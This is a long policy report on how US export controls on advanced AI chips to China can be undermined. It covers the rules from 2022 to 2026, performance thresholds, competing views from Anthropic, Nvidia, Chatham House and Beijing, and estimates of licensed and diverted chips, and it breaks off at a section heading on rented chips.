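# How US export controls on advanced AI chips can be undermined: efficiency gains, open-weight models, financing and rare earths

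## What the US chip controls restrict and what they are meant to achieve

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to obtain a licence before they ship the most advanced AI chips, called controlled chips in this report, to China. The same requirement applies to many of the machines and some of the memory that Chinese firms would need to make such chips themselves. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. For most of this period BIS has reviewed applications for China under a "presumption of denial", so applicants could expect a refusal.

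The controls limit access to compute, the computing power used for AI, which is measured in operations performed or in chips of a stated performance. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why governments regulate compute rather than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect. Sellers can withhold chips from particular buyers, whereas a published algorithm is available to everyone. Officials can also count operations.

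### Why AI depends on a few companies' chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and using it consists mostly of multiplying matrices. Ordinary processors are poorly suited to this. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally developed for computer graphics, performs the same operation on thousands of numbers at once, which is why it became the standard hardware for AI (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). In 2017 Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, added circuits built only for matrix operations. Each one multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third in a single clock cycle.

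Chips have improved quickly since then. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI, doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, Nvidia's best chip becomes more than four times as fast in three years, while a buyer restricted by a fixed performance limit and with no other supplier can't get a faster chip than before.

Developers use the chips for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters on thousands of linked chips over weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A single request takes few chips, but a service with hundreds of millions of users takes many. Training depends heavily on arithmetic speed and fast links between chips. In inference, a model typically writes its answer one fragment at a time and fetches its parameters from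 memory for each fragment, so memory speed often limits how fast it runs. The two now overlap, because reinforcement learning trains a model on the scores of its many attempts at a problem, and producing those attempts is inference. In *The H20 Problem*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, therefore treats inference as central to training.

Nvidia designs its chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them with processes tailored to Nvidia's designs. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the processor come almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Each step therefore has one to three leading suppliers, all in the United States or in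 places that work closely with it, so a rule that binds those few firms binds nearly the whole market. AMD's best chip of 2025 was slightly faster than Nvidia's in 16-bit arithmetic, but buying from AMD does not get around the controls, because AMD is also American and also buys from TSMC. The chokepoint can hurt American buyers too. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* points out that older and newer Nvidia chips compete for much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity, so when supply is tight, a chip for China can mean one fewer for a US customer.

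### The rules from 2022 to 2026

BIS sent notices to Nvidia and AMD in late August 2022, then issued a general rule on 7 October. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) describes the rule's main parts as controls on advanced chips, controls on chipmaking, and wider "foreign direct product" rules. The foreign direct product rules extend US licensing to goods that factories abroad, including those in Taiwan, make with American technology.

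The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded two thresholds, one for arithmetic performance and one for the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. Nvidia slowed the links, kept most of the arithmetic performance, and sold the resulting chips to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for link speed, which brought the A800 and H800 under control from 17 November. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a companion rule added more types of chipmaking equipment and extended those licence requirements to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20.

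In December 2024 BIS (2024) added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools to its export controls. The memory limit mattered because a Chinese firm that can make a good processor still needs fast memory to go with it. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that exporters could generally still ship memory built to the old HBM2 standard, but not to its successors. On the same day BIS put 140 organisations on the Entity List, a register of parties that exporters may not supply without a licence. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* links all of them to advanced chip production. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) includes these measures in a series of new rules issued between the last weeks of the Biden administration and the first weeks of Donald Trump's second term.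 The most ambitious was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that would also have covered some model weights. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, but in July it agreed to let sales resume, during trade talks that involved Chinese rare earths. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* reports that by that autumn Washington had approved H20 exports only in limited quantities. In October 2025, at Busan in South Korea, the two governments agreed to a trade truce under which each would suspend some of its restrictions. On the American side, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused a rule that had extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates of the listed companies.

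In December 2025 the administration went further and agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, on condition that the US government collect 25% of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the procedure on 15 January 2026. BIS now reviews applications for the H200 and its equivalents case by case, and exporters must certify, among other things, that shipments to China will not exceed half of what they have shipped to US customers. The latest step, the November 2026 rule, took effect on 19 November and covers overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. It uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order changed the official term. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a steady tightening since 2022, despite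 interruptions. The number of controlled activities has grown steadily, but the official measure of performance shows that the best chip Nvidia may sell to China has not become steadily weaker.

### How a performance threshold works

That measure is total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can in theory perform, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The 2 is there because industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. Data sheets already include it, so in practice one multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length.

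Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* lists the H20's speed as 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, and the score is the same (296 × 8 = 2,368). Speed is multiplied by bit length so that a manufacturer can't change a chip's score simply by quoting its speed on shorter numbers.

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip falls into the stricter category at a TPP of 4,800. A lower category starts at 2,400 for all but the least dense chips. The rule also tests performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. This stops a company from selling many small, efficient chips that each stay below the main threshold but together replace a large one. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is controlled if its density is 3.2 or more. Nvidia designed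 the H20 to fit the rule. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, and its processor measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 2.9, also below the limit.

The H200 scores about 15,800 and Nvidia's B300, the strongest chip of 2025, about 56,000. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore put the B300 at 3.54 times the performance of the H200, compared with 23.6 times that of the H20. The B300 also has 3.54 times the performance of the H800, the best chip Chinese buyers could legally buy under the original 2022 rule, because the H800 kept the H100's arithmetic performance and the H200 uses the same processor as the H100. The January 2026 policy therefore allowed Chinese buyers a best chip with the same arithmetic performance as the one they could buy before November 2023.

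These ratios compare individual chips, while the compute gap is the ratio of the total compute available to US developers to the total available to Chinese developers. A buyer of weaker chips can buy more of them, but the same amount of compute then costs more. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that a dollar spent on B300s bought 5.16 times as much TPP as a dollar spent on H20s, and 2.57 times as much as a dollar spent on H200s.

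TPP also leaves out memory. The H20 moves 4.0 terabytes per second between memory and processor, somewhat more than the standard H100, which is why IFP could describe it as 20% faster than the H100 at inference. Tom's Hardware put it at 3.3 to 6.69 times slower in AI work, but the upper end of that range is the ratio of the two chips' peak arithmetic speeds, and arithmetic is often not what limits inference. BIS has since taken some account of memory by limiting its January 2026 policy to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

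### Three aims

People who argue over whether the controls "work" often have different aims in mind, and the official texts support more than one.

One aim of the controls is denial, which means keeping China from acquiring a given capability at all. The 2023 rule leans toward this aim in describing the controls as critical for "preventing or limiting" the development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance systems. Under this aim, a delay is worth little. Once a Chinese developer has a model with the dangerous capability, the controls have failed in that respect, even if it took two years longer.

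Another aim is to keep a lead. This is measured by the capability lag, the number of months a Chinese or open model takes to match a US model's measured performance. The January 2026 policy fits this aim far better than denial. BIS justifies the policy by the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and selling last generation's chips makes sense only if being ahead is enough.

The remaining aim is to limit deployment, meaning how many people, companies and military units in China can use advanced AI, and how intensively. Deployment depends more on the total stock of chips than on the quality of the best model. The cap on H200 shipments serves this aim. The November 2026 rule does so in part, because BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists running advanced models, as well as training them, among the things it should prevent, though it exempts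 the systems that recommend products and posts.

Selling H20s to China can defeat much of the limit on deployment while leaving the American lead in training in place. For a large training run, a Chinese developer needs between six and seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic speed of one H100, plus the power and networking to run them. For serving a finished model to users, however, each H20 is about as good as the banned H100, or better. The two uses overlap somewhat, because reinforcement learning lets a developer use good inference chips to build better models, and the overlap has grown as that method has spread.

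### What counts as undermining the controls

A channel undermines the controls to the extent that it reduces the effect they would otherwise have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese models would trail American ones by 4 months without controls and by 16 months with watertight ones. The full effect is then 12 months, and a channel that cuts the lag from 16 months to 13 removes a quarter of it. The same calculation works for the compute gap or the number of users China can serve. When the aim is denial, a channel matters only if it helps a developer cross the threshold.

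Under this definition, an impressive Chinese model is not in itself evidence that the controls have failed, since without them it might have come sooner or been better. A new method that both sides adopt may lower everyone's costs without changing China's lag, though it could still give China capabilities the controls were meant to deny it. The effects of different channels cannot simply be added together, because a better algorithm multiplies the value of every smuggled chip.

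Four indirect channels could weaken the controls without a single controlled chip crossing a border.

- Better algorithms reduce the compute that a task needs. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a method does so, and a gain of three lets 1,000 chips do the work of 3,000.
- Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters their developers publish, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt them; a related route is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.
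- Money from outside US reach can pay for Chinese chips, factories and data centres.
- China dominates the refining of rare earths, seventeen metallic elements of which several are essential to strong magnets, and its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs China's own export controls, can withhold them until Washington relaxes its rules.

The direct leaks, which deliver the compute itself, are diversion, remote access and licensed sales. Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country without a licence to receive them, and smuggling is its most obvious form. Remote access means renting chips in another country's data centre and using them over the internet. BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May that companies with headquarters in China need a licence for controlled chips wherever they operate, but a company that rents chips neither imports nor owns them. BIS (2026) presented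 the November rule as a way to bring such arrangements into line with the limits on physical shipments. Licensed sales are legal and deliberate, but they reduce the controls' effect as surely as smuggling does. Ansari observes that the controls depend on the ability to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries and block equivalent access through the cloud, but do not themselves provide any of these abilities.

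China's own chip production does not breach the controls, but it affects how much other ways of undermining them matter. Ten thousand smuggled chips would matter a great deal if China could make few of its own, but much less if it made millions. A more efficient algorithm, by contrast, becomes more valuable as the number of chips available to run it grows.

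## The main views on whether the controls still work

Most people in this debate accept that, in late 2026, Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones and their best models trail the best American ones by months. They disagree about why the lag is so short and what Washington should do next, and most take one of five positions.

### Compute is decisive and time is short

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has set out this position most fully. Its *2028* (May 2026) describes compute as the most important ingredient of frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models. Chinese labs have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, so in Anthropic's view the shortage of chips is what holds them back.

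Anthropic gives two reasons why Chinese labs are still only months behind. They use controlled chips that are smuggled in or rented from foreign data centres, and they distil American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies may secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stop both, but it does not show how it arrived at that figure.

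The urgency comes from a feedback loop in which more compute lets a lab run more experiments, the experiments yield better algorithms, and better models then do part of the research on their successors. An early advantage in chips can therefore grow into a larger advantage in models. Anthropic adds the safety argument that when two countries are equally advanced in AI, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly.

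Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since tied the controls to a plan for slowing AI down. In September he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), again combines limits on the speed of development with "holding the line on export controls".

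Many members of Congress want similar measures. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) finds that Congress still treats denial as feasible. It describes bills that would extend the controls to cloud services and give legislators more say over licences. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify that their AI chips stay in authorised locations. The Institute for Progress takes the same position.

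This position depends on the leaks being the main reason for the short lag. The lag would also be short if compute mattered less than Anthropic believes. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to close the leaks and see whether the lag grows. The November 2026 rule partly closes one leak, but it has been in force for only a few weeks.

Closing leaks also means regulating more companies. The November rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that a policy meant for a narrow set of critical technologies has gradually spread across much of the chip industry. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Mueller (2026) thinks this is unavoidable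 because controls on compute can't work without covering ever more of the digital economy.

### The controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that the controls hurt American companies and help their Chinese competitors. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Ma, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, 2025). By May 2026 he was saying that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips (eWeek, *Jensen Huang*, 2026). He has also said that the export policy has "largely backfired" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*).

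Huang's best argument concerns software. Programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, run best on Nvidia chips, so each new program gives buyers another reason to choose them. Huang says that China has more AI researchers than any other country. The models they release to the world will run best on whichever chips they work on. If those are Huawei's rather than Nvidia's, Huawei can sell chips wherever the models are popular. Big Technology, a newsletter otherwise critical of how Huang makes his case, considers this his strongest point.

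Tech Policy Press offers some support, describing Huawei as the main beneficiary of the controls because it gained a protected home market and spent more on research and production. It notes that Huawei executives have openly acknowledged US policy's role. David Sacks, who advises Donald Trump on technology, has sided with Huang. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes this camp's policy as a bet that Chinese dependence on American compute will give the US leverage.

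The bet works only if China stays dependent when allowed to buy, and there are reasons to doubt that it would. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main industrial programmes for chips years before the controls. Mueller, who agrees with Huang, notes that the Chinese government discourages its companies from buying Nvidia chips and in May 2024 set up a third national chip fund, worth $47 billion. The H200 provides a partial test. BIS had been ready to license it since January 2026, yet four months later Huang described the market as already lost. The licence conditions may be part of the reason, but Beijing's preference for its own suppliers probably is too.

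Huang seems to accept that the damage is lasting. In an October 2026 interview quoted in *Jensen Huang's defense of China under scrutiny after alleged spy affair* (Carbonaro, 2026), he called the restrictions a mistake that is "hard to unwind". If he is right, his argument works better as a criticism of the 2022 and 2023 decisions than as a reason to relax the controls now.

### Whether AI that builds AI gives one side a decisive lead

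Huang and Anthropic also have different periods in mind. A chip sold to China adds to Chinese compute at once, while any effect on Huawei's growth takes years to appear. Someone who expects the decisive events before 2030 will therefore give more weight to the added compute. The International Center for Law & Economics had already treated timelines as central to the choice in *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, written as Trump's second term was beginning.

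Rhodium Group now centres the debate on a more specific version of this question, which is whether "full" recursive self-improvement (RSI) would give the leader a decisive advantage or change things gradually. RSI is the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. Labs have done this in part for years, using AI to write code and tune the operation of their chips. In full RSI, models would build their successors without human help, which Rhodium Group considers not yet possible but perhaps near.

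Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls conclude that the United States has limited time to use its advantage in compute. According to Rhodium Group, this reasoning also implies that if full recursive self-improvement is dangerous enough to justify limiting the pace of AI development at home, the United States can accept those limits only if China slows down too.

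Huang regards recursive self-improvement (RSI) as ordinary engineering. Long Yue's *Jensen Huang Speaks Out* (2026, in Chinese) reports that at a technology conference in September he described RSI as a combination of familiar methods, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and accused some people of "weaponising" the term. He said a company can use these methods internally but must still test the product before release. This responds to the fear of losing control of AI, but it doesn't address whether the first company to automate its research would pull away from the others, which is the question that matters for export controls.

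Faster research does not by itself lengthen the lag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese lab trails an American one by six months, and that research doubles in speed once a lab's models reach a certain level. By the time the Chinese lab reaches that level, the American lab has worked at double speed for six months and made a year's worth of progress at the old pace, so the gap between their models has doubled. But if Chinese research then also doubles in speed, the Chinese lab still matches each American model six months later.

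The lag grows only if the Chinese lab gets a smaller boost. If its factor were 1.5 instead of 2, it would take ten months to match the model that the American lab had built after two years' worth of progress beyond that level. A smaller boost is plausible because automated researchers run on chips, so a lab with fewer chips can run fewer of them. But a Chinese lab that could distil American models, or use them in its own research, would make up some of the difference. The case for a decisive lead therefore depends on fast RSI, a large compute gap, and American labs keeping their best models out of Chinese hands.

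Even a long lead in AI may not bring the power people expect. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a better model would lead to military dominance, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances would stop mattering. He also asks why, if AI did become powerful enough to make these irrelevant, anyone should assume the United States would still control it.

### The controls are worth trading

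The Trump administration has often treated chips as something to bargain with. According to CEPA, the White House believes it can shape China's technological rise but not stop it, and its priorities are to depend less on adversaries and bring critical production home. To an official who thinks this way, a control that only delays China matters less than secure mineral supplies, access to the Chinese market or a share of the revenue. The return of the H20 during talks about rare earths and the 25% charge on H200 sales both fit this approach.

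The website Foreign Policy in Focus (FPIF) reads the H200 decision differently, as an admission that blanket denial brought little security and cost American industry a great deal. If the control was useless, Washington gave up nothing by selling access, but if it was worth something, it matters what Washington got in return and whether it could later withdraw the access. Washington cannot take back chips that have already reached China, while Beijing can suspend a mineral licence at any time.

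The bargain also works only if Beijing wants what Washington is offering. In May 2026 Huang said that China had all the chips it needed, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. If that were true, Washington could get very little in exchange for easing the controls.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to threaten trade restrictions to win a deal that binds both countries. Under his plan, the controls would be part of the pressure for mutual restraint, whereas Amodei wants to keep them in place during talks.

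The administration does not consistently follow the transactional line. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November 2026 rule, which BIS issued days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House prevent a full commitment to either trade or enforcement. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that the repeated reversals make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, which supply much of the industry, to plan.

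### Chips matter less than they did

Chatham House, a London policy institute, also believes that the last two administrations have overrated chips. Its April 2026 commentary gives three reasons why chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint. First, demand for AI is so strong that smuggling is profitable. Second, developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and more efficient inference. The commentary's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. Third, countries benefit from AI by using it widely, and smaller, cheaper models are often good enough for that.

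The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, makes a similar case. It accepts that the controls bought time, but argues that they also pushed Chinese companies to make progress in AI less dependent on the quantity of hardware. Huang also says that scarce compute is forcing Chinese companies to design more efficient models, in a conversation that Wallstreetcn published in Chinese as *Jensen Huang on Chinese AI Companies* (2026).

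The argument about wide use is the most persuasive of the three. If the aim is to limit deployment, year-old models still matter, because a country with enough chips to run them can gain a great deal from them. But this means wide use depends on chips too, which is a problem for Chatham House.

The argument that efficiency gains undermine the controls assumes that better methods help the side with fewer chips more than the side with many. Anthropic disagrees, arguing that algorithmic progress multiplies the effect of compute and that finding new methods itself takes compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* adds that advances made in one country soon reach the other, and finds no strong evidence in DeepSeek or in Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, that China uses compute more efficiently. However, the essay predicts that China will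 do best in applications, which supports Chatham House's point about the value of wide use.

Chatham House would keep the controls but objects to relying on border controls alone. It would add limits on the compute available for training powerful models, rules on who may run which queries, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. Two of these measures concern access to computing, so even Chatham House assumes that compute is still worth controlling.

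### The controls are coercion, and self-reliance is the answer

Chinese officials publicly argue that the controls are illegitimate and rarely discuss how many months they delay China. The day after BIS issued the November rule, the Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and an attempt to apply American law abroad. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the United States stretches the idea of national security, interferes in China's trade with other countries and disrupts global supply chains. MOFCOM said that Amodei's September essay was further proof that the United States pursues "technological hegemony".

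The Chinese argument is strongest on Amodei's proposed slowdown. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, pointed out that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society likewise asks what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also withholds compute. Anthropic answers that talks go best when the United States has a large lead. That gives Beijing little reason to join them early. Trump opposes the slowdown for the opposite reason, calling it a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

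Beijing's practical goal is to stop needing American chips. *What the interrogation of Jensen Huang is really all about* (2026) reports that in 2025 the government published a plan, with heavy public funding, to lead the world in AI by the end of the decade. For the plan to succeed, Chinese factories have to make enough good chips before the shortage does lasting harm. People in the industry sound less confident than the officials. Anthropic cites Chinese executives who name the shortage of compute as a main constraint, including one who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". These executives have a motive to stress the shortage because they want chips, but they are also best placed to see its effects.

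### Who gains from which policy

Nvidia and its shareholders would gain directly from looser rules, though the company hardly needs the Chinese market to survive. Its quarterly revenue had risen 85% in a year to $81.6 billion when Huang spoke of conceding that market. Nvidia also has access to the officials who enforce the controls. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) describes how Nvidia's general counsel called the Commerce official responsible for export controls in 2025 about an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. Megaspeed denies that its chips reached China. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused the investigation after Nvidia contacted BIS. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026.

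Huang resigned that month after reports of an affair with Megaspeed's former chief executive, and a reported US intelligence memo suggested that China might have recruited her. Beijing calls the claims a smear, and Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. Huang returned after 11 days, and Trump claimed credit for his return in an interview reproduced in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). According to The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026), Huang's answers to lawmakers in December showed how close he is to the White House.

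Anthropic has a commercial interest in the debate. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that it competes with Chinese open-source models, so a policy that holds back Chinese labs also protects its sales. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that the company was preparing to go public and was winning the race it wanted to slow. Sacks portrayed Huang's resignation as a victory for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies and suggested that Huang's support for open-source AI was one reason for the campaign against him. In July Amodei rejected the related charge that he wants to suppress open models. He said in *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) that he objects instead to selling chips to China.

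Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about the controls but have business ties. In an April 2026 interview transcribed in thetranscriptdesk's *Jensen Huang*, Huang says that Nvidia has invested in Anthropic, and he credits Anthropic with all the growth in demand for Google's rival AI chips. Huawei also has a large stake in the outcome. It benefits from the controls that Anthropic defends because they keep Nvidia, its strongest competitor, out of its home market.

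None of this shows that anyone is wrong, but remarks that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. One example is Huang's description of Chinese companies as very heavily constrained by a lack of compute, which suggests that the controls are working. It also seems to conflict with his earlier claim that China has all the chips it needs. That claim may have been about the Chinese state rather than commercial labs, because he went on to speak of national security.

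### The questions that separate the views

Five questions of fact run through these arguments. The table gives the answer that each position needs.

| Question | Close the leaks (Anthropic) | Controls backfire (Huang) | Trade the controls | Chips matter less (Chatham House) | Self-reliance (Beijing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the compute gap? | Large, and larger still without leaks | Shrinking, as Chinese chipmakers grow | Large enough that China will pay for US chips | Any size will do | Temporary |
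| Can efficiency replace chips? | No | Only in part, or China would not need US chips | No, or the chips lose their price | Yes, to a large extent | Enough to bridge the shortage |
| Does capability travel without chips? | Only by routes that Washington can close | Yes, so it matters whose chips the models favour | Little depends on it | Yes | Yes |
| Can money buy substitutes? | No, while key tools and memory remain out of reach | Yes, once controls guarantee local demand | Not soon | Little depends on it | Yes |
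| Can minerals force concessions? | No, or Washington can bear the cost | Little depends on it | Yes, so that a deal is worth making | Little depends on it | Yes, to hold off tighter rules |

Estimates of the first quantity differ widely. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030, American compute is 3 to 17 times what Chinese companies can use, depending on enforcement and China's own production. The answers also affect one another. If efficiency could largely replace chips, Anthropic's strategy would fail, and so would Huang's hope of keeping China dependent and the administration's hope of getting a good price.

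## How much computing power China has despite the controls

Chinese companies buy AI chips that the US government licenses for sale, obtain controlled chips diverted to China, rent chips in other countries, and buy chips made in China. Nobody publishes a total for this computing power, so analysts estimate each source separately from customs records, court cases, satellite images and factory data.

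Their estimates are hard to compare, partly because they use different units. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and the research group Epoch AI both count in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, so an H200 counts as 1 and an H20 as 0.15. Other analysts count in B300-equivalents. A B300 is worth about 2.3 H100s at 8 bits but 3.5 by TPP, because its TPP score comes from its faster 4-bit arithmetic. The choice of measure can change a total by half. Both units also ignore memory speed, so they understate how useful H20s are for inference.

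### Licensed sales

Licensed sales have added little to China's computing power since the Trump administration agreed to H200 exports in December 2025. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by early November.

Opponents of the policy had feared far larger deliveries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concluded that if the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Grunewald estimates that actual deliveries are just over 1% of that three million. He is one analyst, and US law keeps individual licence records confidential, so the true figure could be quite different. But it would have to be many times higher before licensed H200s became a major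 part of Chinese compute.

The older H20s are harder to count because Nvidia reports its revenue from China but not how many chips it sold there. On the 8-bit measure, 100,000 H20s add only 15,000 H100-equivalents.

### Diverted chips

The highest estimate of diversion comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip supply chain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly 1.2 million H100s, not counting power for cooling. If many of the chips are newer models, which do more arithmetic per watt, the number of H100-equivalents is higher.

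SemiAnalysis relies partly on private sources, but it also uses public trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap may not come from smuggling, because Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, whereas China records the country that made it. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then on to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan, whether or not the server was smuggled. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence.

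The prices are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues divide the total value of the Indonesian and Malaysian trade by the number of units, which gives an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. That is far too much for ordinary servers, even though the average includes some of them. The average also rose steeply in 2026. From such figures, they conclude that the suspicious trade was worth at least about $11 billion in 2026. This estimate excludes chips that stay in Malaysia, where Chinese customers use them remotely.

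Licensed H200s also reached China in 2026 and could explain some of the rise in price, but probably not much. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese customers, paid an average of about $34,000 per Nvidia chip. At that price, 40,000 H200s would cost about $1.4 billion, and $11 billion would buy about 325,000 chips.

Those 325,000 chips would draw about 0.4 gigawatts, or little more than a quarter of the SemiAnalysis total. The rest must have arrived in earlier years or by routes these trade figures miss. Nanos and colleagues believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but they share the details only with paying subscribers. The public evidence therefore supports an estimate of a few hundred thousand diverted chips in 2026 fairly well. The 1.5-gigawatt total is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

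Individual cases also point to hundreds of thousands of chips. Grunewald cites a report that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, worth at least $7.5 billion. The report relies on two people who know her. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling servers to China. A Bangkok company in that case reportedly received servers worth at least about $2.5 billion. Running them would have required more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Analysts can't just add such cases together, because the same chips may appear in more than one.

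Comparing chip purchases with available electricity is one of the better ways to detect diversion, since a large cluster can't run without enough power. Chinese financing documents can also provide evidence. According to Grunewald, some show Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes them. The buyers in most of the alleged cases also look suspicious, because they are little-known companies that order far more AI chips than they have any obvious use for.

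The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to prove suspected chip smuggling. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited it in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Jensen Huang said it had counted every one. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

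The government was relying on a seller to audit one of its own largest customers in the region. According to Rhodium Group, Commerce also delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months, even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act. BIS listed the company in November, along with six other Southeast Asian entities. A listing makes it harder for a company to buy more chips but doesn't affect chips that have already gone to China.

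### Rented chips

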